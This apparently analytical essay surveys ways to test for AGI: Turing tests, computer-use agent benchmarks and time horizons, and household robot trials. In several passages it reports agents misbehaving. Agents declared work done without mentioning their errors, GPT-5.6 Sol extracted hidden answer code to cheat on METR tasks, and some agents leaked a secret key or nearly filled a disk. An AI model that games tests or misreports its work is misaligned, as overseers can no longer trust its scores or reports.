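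### Longer and harder tests in 2026

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran an experiment in Finnish with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle because Finnish makes up little of a model's training data and differs a lot between formal writing and everyday speech. They had the model write its own persona prompt, which partly answers the worry that the results reflect the researchers' skill at prompting rather than the model's ability. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 got it wrong and three were undecided.

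The length is less impressive than it sounds, because judges asked about five questions each and were also answering someone else's questions in the same session. The 36 games may also have been too few to detect a moderate advantage for the judges.

The judges' mistakes are more informative than their score. In 23 exchanges they treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but they were right in only two, because the slang usually came from the model. Questions aimed at the known limits of language models worked better. This suggests that judges who understood current models would do better, but Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and knowledge of language models.

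Wellyanto and colleagues made the test harder in another way, by asking a machine to imitate one person in conversation with that person's friends. They built a system from ten years of one author's messages. In ten-minute text chats, the friends chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed with a friend imitating the author, the judges chose the system in 7 of 10. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. The rules also banned questions a friend would naturally ask, such as what they gave the author for a birthday.

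Speech has been much harder for machines than text. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people listened to short recorded conversations and judged whether one speaker was human. None of the nine voice systems passed. Listeners judged the systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese. The systems followed the conversation nearly as well as people did, but listeners could recognize them by their flat intonation and assistant-like manner. Familiarity with AI did help here, as the most experienced listeners were right 78.8% of the time and the least experienced 64.2%.

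Those recordings date from 2025, and the gap may be closing. In October 2026 China's Science and Technology Daily reported a video test by the San Francisco company Tavus, in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (张, 2026). After a one-minute call with the company's Griffin-Lite model, 26 of 54 people (48%) thought they had spoken to a human, compared with 2.4% for its previous system. The test was two-party and very short, so it is much weaker evidence than the text results.

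None of these experiments comes close to Kurzweil and Kapor's conditions. Language models have passed the conversational tier's standard test in text exchanges of a few messages with ordinary judges. It is still unknown how they would do against a determined expert over two hours.

### The argument that language is enough

Some people think a system that has mastered language is already an AGI, whatever the judges decide. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made this case in 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. Agüera y Arcas restated it in September 2026 to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Put together, the argument goes like this:

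1. A narrow system does only the tasks its designers trained it to do. A general system can also do tasks that nobody trained it for.
2. Developers train language models on one task, predicting the next word. But predicting text about any subject requires a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar.
3. A model trained this way can take on a new task from a description or a few examples. Someone can invent a word puzzle and explain its rules, and the model can try to solve it.
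4. People can describe almost any information task in words, so there is no fixed list of tasks that the model can attempt.
5. Generality is separate from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were clumsy but general.

It follows that language models are general, and that their many mistakes count against their performance rather than their generality. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering language gives a system a much broader range of abilities.

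This does not depend on passing a Turing test. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warn against confusing fluency with intelligence, and recall that Mitsuku, an older chatbot, sometimes fooled judges by changing the subject and reciting a stored passage.

The fourth step limits the 2023 essay's conclusion to information tasks that people can pose and answer in ordinary language and that somebody can score. These include advising on a tax return but not fixing a sink, and it's debatable whether they include logging in and filing the return. Agüera y Arcas now adds that models can call on other software where they are weak, which would let them use computers through language. That may be right, but having access to software is some way short of completing tasks with it reliably.

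Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023) that breathless predictions about AGI are nothing new. He recalled that Minsky apparently once thought computer vision could be solved in a summer. The field's record of such predictions is a good reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't show which step of the argument fails.

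### Imitation, brain damage and slow learning

The oldest complaint about the Turing test is that imitating an intelligent being doesn't make a machine intelligent. Jones and Bergen's results support this. GPT-4o with the basic prompt did no better than ELIZA, though nobody thinks the two are equally intelligent. The persona prompt, which told GPT-4.5 what kind of person to be, doubled its win rate. Interrogators also tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it *didn't* know something, so a machine can lose by being too knowledgeable. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. *RogueAI* (2026) goes further and argues that fluent text, once a scarce sign of thought, is now everywhere.

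Talking like a member of a group does take real competence. Segersven and Henttonen note that in earlier research even Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland found it difficult to pass as majority Finns. But this is competence at belonging, which a good tax adviser may lack. The complaint seems decisive against using the test to measure intelligence. It weakens Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument much less, because they rely on what models can do with unfamiliar tasks.

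Musser raises a different objection, based on brain damage. People who lose the ability to understand or produce words can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Language is therefore a separate faculty in humans, and there is no obvious reason why mastering it should lead to the others. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models are built differently and have no clear separation between language and reasoning.

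The patients are weaker evidence than they first appear. They show that reasoning can survive without language, but the argument depends on language being impossible to master without reasoning. GPT-5 is a better counterexample. *A Definition of AGI* gives it full marks for reading and writing but zero for storing long-term memories, so mastering language did not bring every other ability with it.

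Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how the models learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, whereas today's models are trained on the whole internet. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject any definition based on how a system is built, so they don't care how much it had to read if it passes a good enough test.

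That answer works only if the tests include learning. A new employee picks up a company's odd habits in a few weeks from a handful of examples. A model can learn from examples in its prompt, but that isn't the same as getting better at a job month after month. If a model learns too slowly to do that, Bach's objection is about performance as well as design.

Goertzel raised a related doubt when he told Musser that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI said within days of Astra's release that a stronger internal model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had then formalized and verified it. The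 proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the review came out. If it holds up, Goertzel's criticism will be hard to sustain as a claim about language models in general.

### A model that won't pretend

A model trained to say that it is an AI whenever anyone asks will fail every Turing test, however well it talks. Jones and Bergen say that a language model with no prompt would fail for this kind of trivial reason. One commenter on Manifold's question thinks nobody will ever train a model to lie as much as Kurzweil's wager requires, so he should lose under a strict reading of the rules.

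So far, about a page of instructions has been enough to get models to pose as human, without special training. That could change, since the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that deal directly with people to disclose that they are AI. Tavus is building mandatory disclosure into Griffin-Lite and has held back a wide release because the model seems too human.

Li and colleagues dealt with the problem by telling the voice systems to hide their identity and discarding recordings in which they revealed it anyway. This separates honesty from ability, but it also makes the systems look better by removing the conversations in which they broke character. Even so, the systems failed. For a tier, "declined to play" would be a more accurate result than "failed" when a system reveals that it's a machine. Matching a person in conversation doesn't require claiming to be one, and a model that explains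 the landlord's letter as well as a good adviser has done the task even if it starts by saying that it's a machine.

### A model that passes and can't finish the work

The opposite case, a system that talks like a person but can't do a day's work, is no longer hypothetical. AGI Society's review of Astra relies on earlier GPT models for evidence that Astra can pass Turing's game. If Astra talks as well as those models did, it belongs in the conversational tier. But it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of workplace tasks.

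People find this confusing because the abilities usually come together in humans. Someone who can discuss their job intelligently for two hours can probably also fill in a form and notice when a payment fails. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig similarly point out that a person who passes the bar exam has many related skills the exam never checks, while the models of 2023 could pass it without being fit to practice law.

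Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed replacing the conversation with a "modern Turing test" in which an AI must turn $100,000 into a million dollars online. The AI could do the market research and write the emails to suppliers through language alone, but it would also have to place the orders, keep the listings up to date and still have the money at the end.

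## Full computer use as the second tier

The computer tier covers whatever a competent person can do with a computer and an internet connection, from writing reports to fixing software. This definition doesn't specify who counts as competent or how long the work can last, and the published versions of the tier differ mostly on those two points.

### The remote worker as a standard

The usual model for this tier is the remote employee, whom colleagues know only through a screen. An AI that could take such a job is often called a "drop-in remote worker", a phrase the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner popularized in 2024. He meant an agent that joins a company much as a new hire would and then works on projects by itself. The comparison is convenient because employers already know how to judge a remote worker.

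In *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, Ng proposes turning the comparison into an exam, which he calls the Turing-AGI Test. For example, a judge might train the test subject as a call center operator and then have it take calls, with feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. The subject has no webcam, so the test covers slightly less than the whole tier.

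Ng wants the judge to keep the work secret until the test because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published set of questions, and because a fixed set covers only a small part of what people can do. He also thinks the original Turing test rewards the wrong things. In the Loebner Prize, a competition based on that test, imitating human typing errors may have helped programs more than intelligence did.

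Ng doesn't specify how many jobs a system must try, which matters because a system could be an excellent call center operator but a poor bookkeeper. To show that a system had reached the tier, judges would have to test it on many different jobs and pay a skilled person to do each one for comparison. That would cost far more than an automatically graded benchmark.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets a much higher standard for what he calls "full" AGI. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he defines it as a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts, without help or oversight. It could take over any job done mostly by computer or phone and perform at least as well as the current worker. Aguirre acknowledges that no human has this kind of intelligence, and compares it to the combined intelligence of a large group of top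 experts. METR's definition also sets an expert standard, but over months of work rather than the several days in Ng's test.

Even the most modest version of this tier requires a wider range of skills than any person has. A competent accountant usually can't also edit films and debug a database, but a system at this tier has to do all three jobs as well as a competent person in each.

### How a computer-use agent works

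A computer-use agent combines an AI model with a program that operates a computer on the model's behalf. They work in a loop:

1. The program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, along with the user's instructions.
2. The model works out what is on the screen and chooses an action, such as clicking at a certain point or typing some text.
3. The program carries out the action and waits for the screen to update.
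4. The model looks at a new screenshot to check the result. The click may have missed, or a pop-up may have covered the button.
5. The model keeps a record of anything it will need later, such as which receipts it has already entered.

The loop repeats until the model declares the task finished or runs out of steps.

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) gives a simple example in which an agent has to fill in the June total in cell C5 of a spreadsheet and save the file. The agent clicks at the coordinates (210, 237), types "200", presses Enter and declares the task finished. A grading program then checks that C5 contains 200 and that the other cells haven't changed.

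Many agents can also write code or edit files without using the screen. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), which introduced a benchmark of long computer tasks, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those methods and the screen.

Working in code is usually cheaper than working through a browser. When Artificial Analysis gave the top models code tools instead of a browser for the same office tasks, they scored 2 to 3 points higher. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 per attempt with code tools and $2.90 with a browser.

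A person at a computer can write scripts, so this tier should allow agents to write them too. But some workplace software can only be operated through its graphical interface, and an agent that avoids the screen can miss information. GPT-5.5 did worse on tasks where it could learn about a requirement only by going through the steps on screen.

### Short office tasks

The best agents can now complete most short computer tasks. *OSWorld*, which researchers at the University of Hong Kong and three other institutions released in 2024, tests agents on a real desktop with ordinary software. A typical task takes a person about two minutes. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 could complete 83.5% of the tasks in a corrected version of the test.

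Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tried to build a harder test from 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots, and most tasks allowed them 120 turns. In December 2026, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Most of the points they lost were on two tasks that involved following a drawn line, and Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50. The company tried several ways to make the tasks harder, but none produced a fair test that separated the top models on browser use, so it published its findings instead of a ranking.

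The remaining mistakes are mostly misread values, and the agents rarely mention them. Across all the models in the study, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Somebody therefore has to check all the work, even when it contains few mistakes.

### Longer workflows

Agents do much worse when the work is long and its parts depend on each other. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old company website. It must follow a PDF guide, find the right amounts in messy receipts, match them to emails and bank records, and look up the employee's details in an earlier claim. Partway through, a new email changes the task. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user, who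 is simulated by another AI model.

Tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. The full-completion score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. An agent that fills in the whole expense claim but doesn't submit it could get a high partial score and no credit for completion. The table combines results from *OSWORLD 2.0* with later ones from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

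| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |

GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is hard to interpret because the gap between the two columns is so large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement compares it with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are probably partial scores, because a rise from GPT-5.5's partial score of 49.5% to 65.7% would be normal for its successor, while a rise from 13% to 65.7% of tasks fully completed would be enormous. If they are partial scores, Astra scored lower than Opus 5 and may leave many of the tasks unfinished. Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, less than half the median human time.

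It's also unclear what score would match a competent person. Two people completed each task before it went into the benchmark, which shows that the tasks are possible but not how often an ordinary office worker would pass every checkpoint on the first try. If that rate is well below 100%, the agents are closer to human performance than they look. The tasks may also miss things that professionals care about, because the benchmark's own annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks after learning each field from tutorials, software documentation and practice with the programs.

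*OSWORLD 2.0* examined why the models of June 2026 failed. They were good at clicking and coding, but they forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked the user. They did worst when they had to work out something the instructions didn't mention and then keep track of it. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

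Some agents also did damage while working. One pushed a software project to a shared site and leaked a secret access key in one of its files. Another downloaded 372 MB of audio after noticing that the computer had only 398 MB of free disk space. Employers would expect a competent employee to avoid such damage without being told, so a test of this tier should penalize it even when the agent delivers what the user wanted.

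Cost also matters if the standard is a worker a company might hire. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and completed only about one task in five, which comes to roughly $350 per completed task, or more than $200 per hour of human work replaced. Newer models complete more tasks, so these figures are probably out of date.

### Professional work

Other tests are based on work that companies pay for. Agents' Last Exam covers professional tasks and lets agents combine code, web access and ordinary software as they like. Only 34% of its public tasks rely mainly on graphical software. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

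GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis launched in November 2026, is much harder. Its 206 tasks come from eleven fields in which the firm expects the most advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. Safety filters lower both scores by blocking some tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. The firm deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate, so although a low score shows that a system isn't an expert in those eleven fields, it shows little about whether the system could handle typical office work.

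Recent models score from under 20% to 98%, depending on the tasks, partly because the tests require different levels of performance. GDPx is closer to Aguirre's standard of top expertise, while a competent assistant could easily do the office tasks.

The most direct evidence on whether AI models can be "drop-in remote workers" comes from an employer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. As of late 2026, none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Epoch is a single organization that does specialized research, so other employers might reach a different verdict.

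### How small error rates add up

Agents that rarely make a mistake can still fail most long tasks, partly because each step adds another chance of failure. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | 100 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 4% |
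| 99.9% | 90% | 73% |
| 99.97% | 97% | 91% |

The last column uses 318 steps because Claude Opus 4.7 averaged that many per task on OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time. To complete nine in ten tasks of that length, an agent could make only about one mistake in every 3,000 steps.

This is too pessimistic about some mistakes. People often misclick and mistype but still finish their work, because they notice the errors and fix them. An agent that caught most of its errors could finish long tasks with a much lower success rate per step. Current agents are weak at this kind of correction. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, they spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

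The steps aren't independent either. If an agent misreads the rules for an expense claim at the start, it may carry out the next 200 steps perfectly and still submit the wrong claim. Making the agent better at clicking wouldn't prevent that error.

### Time horizons

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do, counted in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so neither horizon measures how long the AI spends working.

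To calculate the horizons, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. The horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50% or 80%.

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Since 2023 it has doubled faster, about every 131 days. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

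Measurements this high are uncertain because METR is running out of tasks that the best models can't do. In January 2026 its collection had 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

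A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

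The 50% and 80% horizons can be used to check the simple error calculation. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its chance of completing a task of length *t* would be 0.5 to the power *t/T*, where *T* is its 50% horizon. This equals 80% when *t* = 0.32*T*, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original results for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would predict 44 minutes at 80%.

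The gap probably exists mainly because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures were therefore due to the particular task rather than chance. The model reaches 80% success only on tasks short enough that few are impossible for it, and those are much shorter than a constant failure rate would suggest.

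Running an agent again helps with tasks it sometimes gets right, but not with those it always gets wrong. In office work, Artificial Analysis found that for four of the models it examined, 29% to 54% of the lost points were for items the model got wrong on every attempt.

Time horizons don't directly measure the computer tier, because METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the measure to other areas, including computer use and self-driving, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model could manage a day of programming but only a few minutes of some other desk job.

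### Colleagues, unwritten knowledge and learning on the job

The hardest cases for the computer tier are jobs that a person can do from a laptop but that no set of instructions fully describes.

Many jobs depend on getting other people to cooperate. Someone organizing a product launch might spend most of the week getting designers and lawyers to agree. This work belongs in the second tier because it all happens through messages and calls, but current tests include little of it. Only six of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 require the agent to ask the user something, and the simulated user responds whenever the agent asks. Real colleagues may forget to reply, or disagree with each other about what they want. If they refuse to deal with an AI at all, the launch could fail for reasons unrelated to the system's ability. A fair comparison would have to separate such refusals from failures to persuade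 people who were willing to listen.

Other work depends on things that nobody wrote down, such as which customer always pays late or why the company stopped using a certain supplier. METR gives its human workers the same instructions as the AI agents, so they start with little context. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire or freelancer about two hours. An experienced employee might do it much faster, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a day of that employee's work. An agent can get some of the missing context by reading years of company email in a few minutes. It would have to get the rest by asking people, but the agents in OSWorld 2.0 tended to guess instead.

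Most people aren't very good at a job in their first week, and employers expect them to learn over months. Ng's test includes some of this learning through its training period and feedback, but it lasts only days. A developer could give an agent a file of notes to read at the start of each day. That should work well for facts, such as how a client likes invoices formatted. It seems less promising for judgment, such as knowing which complaints will go away on their own, because experienced workers often can't explain how they know.

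Whether this kind of learning is required depends on who counts as the competent person. If the comparison is with a new freelancer, an agent could qualify without such learning. If it is with an employee with a year in the job, the agent would have to keep improving or already know enough to make up for not learning. The second standard fits the idea of a remote worker better but is much harder to test. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, ten times the longest time horizon that METR considers reliable.

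## Physical work by robots as the third tier

The physical tier covers ordinary tasks such as cleaning a bathroom, packing a van and helping someone out of a chair, but not surgery or juggling. The system also has to work in places it has never been, since a competent adult can walk into a stranger's kitchen and start washing the dishes.

A robot might fail at those dishes for several different reasons. It has to understand the scene well enough to notice the knife under the foam. It has to plan, so that the greasy pan goes in last. It needs the dexterity to grip a wet glass firmly without breaking it. It needs hardware that survives water, keeps working for months and costs less than the work is worth.

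Cost differs from the others because a million-dollar robot that did all the housework would still show that the system has the ability, even if nobody bought it. Durability affects ability more directly, because a robot whose hand breaks every week can't work reliably.

Developers often build these parts separately. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released one model that plans and another that moves the robot. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the planner, which interprets video, calls software tools and coordinates several robots. *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the other model, Gemini Robotics 2, could make a humanoid robot walk across a room and tidy up, but that its dexterity still lagged.

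### Four proposed tests

Goertzel's coffee test requires a robot to search and experiment in a strange kitchen, but it takes only a few minutes and involves no other people. Goertzel, as MIRI quotes him, also doesn't specify how many houses the robot must succeed in, so a robot that got lucky in one kitchen could pass.

The flat-pack furniture test, which people usually credit to Marcus, removes the need to search by giving the system the parts and printed instructions. The system has to control a robot that builds the product. This requires turning a drawing into precise two-handed work, and mistakes can stay hidden for many steps. If the robot puts a side panel on backwards in step 3, the error may not show until step 20, when the drawers won't fit.

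Goertzel's robot college student has to keep learning for years to earn its degree, but most of the difficulty is mental. A history student, for example, needs very little physical skill. Earning the degree would therefore be good evidence for the lower tiers but weak evidence for the physical tier, unless the degree were in a hands-on field like nursing.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposes the broadest test in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*. A care robot lives with an aging man for ten or twenty years. It has to tell a used tissue on the floor from a sock, fetch things from high shelves and cook meals that suit his health. Later it has to help him in and out of bed and support him in the bathroom. None of the other tests requires the robot to touch a person, and lifting someone frail and unsteady is much harder than lifting a side panel.

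Brooks also wants the robot to have the social skills of a good carer. It must work out who is at the door, keep track of what each relative already knows, and understand Rodney's speech as he begins to forget nouns. It must also not be annoying, as Brooks finds his cash machine, which has asked him for over thirty years whether he would like to use Spanish. If Rodney wets the bed and asks the robot not to tell his children, Brooks expects a robot as intelligent as a person to weigh Rodney's privacy against his health and to be able to explain its decision.

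This is the only one of the four that covers most of the physical tier, but it is also the least practical, because a full trial would take a decade or more. Brooks didn't think it covered everything, so he paired it with a bodiless agent for the computer tier, which plans a hospital dialysis ward as if nobody had ever designed one.

### Wang and Sun's five levels

*Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) proposes a scale instead of a single test, with levels modeled on those for self-driving cars. It defines embodied AGI as AI with a body that interacts in a human-like way and does diverse, open-ended real-world tasks as well as people do.

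| Level | What the robot can do | Driving analogy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One well-defined task, such as grasping objects, including in new surroundings | Speed control |
| 2 | Sequences of simpler actions from a fixed set of skills, such as grasping and then cutting | Parking |
| 3 | Many types of task, but not reliably new ones | Long highway trips while a person monitors |
| 4 | A broad range of tasks it has never seen | Most driving, with a minimum of human intervention |
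| 5 | A wide range of everyday human needs, with an understanding of feelings and relationships | All driving, with no human intervention |

A robot's level depends on four dimensions. "Omnimodal" ability is the range of what it can sense and output, such as hearing a tone of voice, feeling heat and speaking. Humanoid cognition includes self-awareness, an understanding of social ties, a growing memory for skills and the ability to revise old memories. Real-time responsiveness is the ability to adjust while the scene or instruction is changing. Generalization is how far the robot's skills extend to new places and tasks.

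Wang and Sun placed the systems of 2025 between levels 1 and 2. GraspVLA was solidly at level 1 because it could pick things up in varied lighting, against varied backgrounds and at varied heights, but it could only grasp. The original Helix model, from the California robotics company Figure, came close to level 2 because it could split a complex instruction into steps and do many indoor tasks. π0.5 worked in new environments, but Wang and Sun thought its developers had taught it to handle new places rather than different kinds of task.

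They found gaps on the other dimensions too. Most models took in only images and text, and produced only movement. They processed a whole instruction before acting, so they struggled when somebody changed their mind halfway. They showed little social understanding, and most couldn't learn anything after training.

Level 5 requires self-awareness, which is a strange requirement for a robot that does housework. A robot that cared for Rodney perfectly well without it would stay below that level. A deaf robot that could do any chore from written instructions would miss level 3, which requires the full range of senses. The generalization dimension is the best guide to the physical tier, which begins roughly where level 4 does.

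### How a vision-language-action model moves a robot

Most of the robots in this section run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. To make it, Google took a language model that could also process images and trained it to produce robot actions directly.

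The robotics company Physical Intelligence has published a detailed account of a recent model. As Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe it, an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" turns into movement like this:

1. Cameras on the front of the robot and on its wrists take pictures. The model also receives a few earlier frames, taken a second apart, and the current positions of the robot's joints.
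2. A planning model turns the instruction into the next small step, such as "open the fridge door". A person can supply these steps instead.
3. An image generator can draw what the cameras should see when the step is complete. The words "open the fridge door" don't specify how to grasp the handle, but a picture can.
4. A network with about 4 billion parameters combines the images, the text and the joint positions. It began as an ordinary vision-language model, so it could already recognize a fridge before it learned to control a robot.
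5. A smaller network, the "action expert", produces the next 50 motor commands. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into a movement.
6. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model produces a new batch from fresh pictures. Most of the robots take 50 commands a second, so the model replans two or three times a second.

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the recorded movements become more probable. Roughly, it maximizes the average of log π(*a* | *o*, *C*), where *a* is the next batch of actions, *o* is what the robot has recently observed and *C* is the prompt.

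The gradual refinement in step 5 is useful because there is often more than one good way to move. If half the recordings reach to the left of a mug and half to the right, the average movement hits the mug. A model that picks one of the probable movements avoids that.

Clumsy recordings cause a similar problem. Ai and colleagues solve it by labeling each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot performs a task, they always prompt the model for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed that only about 15% of the recordings reached. This lets the model learn from bad attempts without copying them.

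A humanoid robot also has to stay upright. Figure's Helix 02 uses a separate network for that, trained entirely in simulation. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure ran more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel. A second network takes in camera images, touch signals from the fingertips and the position of the whole body, and controls every joint, including those in the fingers.

### Why robot data are scarce

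The classic training data are demonstrations, in which a person operates the robot by remote control while it records pictures and joint movements. Ai and colleagues add many other sources, including recordings of runs by earlier models, corrections people made during those runs, other groups' robot data, first-person videos of people, and images and text from the web.

Text was much easier to get than robot data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (pieces of words), as Lee recalls, and people had written most of that text for other purposes. People don't post joint angles online in daily life. A demonstration requires a robot and a practiced operator for as long as the task takes. In one comparison by Physical Intelligence, the expert operators had an average of 375 hours of practice.

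Videos of people doing chores are far more plentiful. They show what a movement looks like, but not how hard the fingers pressed or which motor commands would make a robot's hand repeat it. Figure is relying on them anyway. In *Project Go-Big*, it announced a partnership to collect data with Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 homes. Its dataset, Index, now grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. That is roughly 50,000 hours a day, more than 130 times what one of those expert operators had done in total. If human video transfers well to robots, the shortage may not last.

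### Chores in strangers' homes

The best evidence that it does transfer comes from Figure's own test in September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoid robots running a new model, Helix 2.5. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the model.

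The scoring was strict. To succeed, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, for example, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), that the evaluation was blind, and that nobody operated the robots remotely.

With 420 trials, chance could move the 56% success rate by about five percentage points either way. The rate is striking for homes the robots had never entered, but it is too low for household use. If failures were independent, a robot with three chores a day would finish all of them on only about 18% of days.

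The robots had also practiced these three chores elsewhere, so the test covered new places and objects but not new tasks. Figure's comparison is also less impressive than it sounds, because the version without Index training, which succeeded only 9% of the time, started from random numbers. A version that started from a ready-made vision-language model, as the earlier Helix 02 did, would have been a better test of whether human video makes the difference.

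In Figure's videos, robots took about a minute and a half to tidy a room and more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Most people could fold four towels in about a minute.

π0.7 has attempted a wider range of tasks. Ai and colleagues tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, with sequences of three to six instructions such as putting things away and cleaning up spills. It followed them much better than the company's earlier models did. It also made espresso, folded laundry and built boxes about as well as versions that the company had trained specifically for each job.

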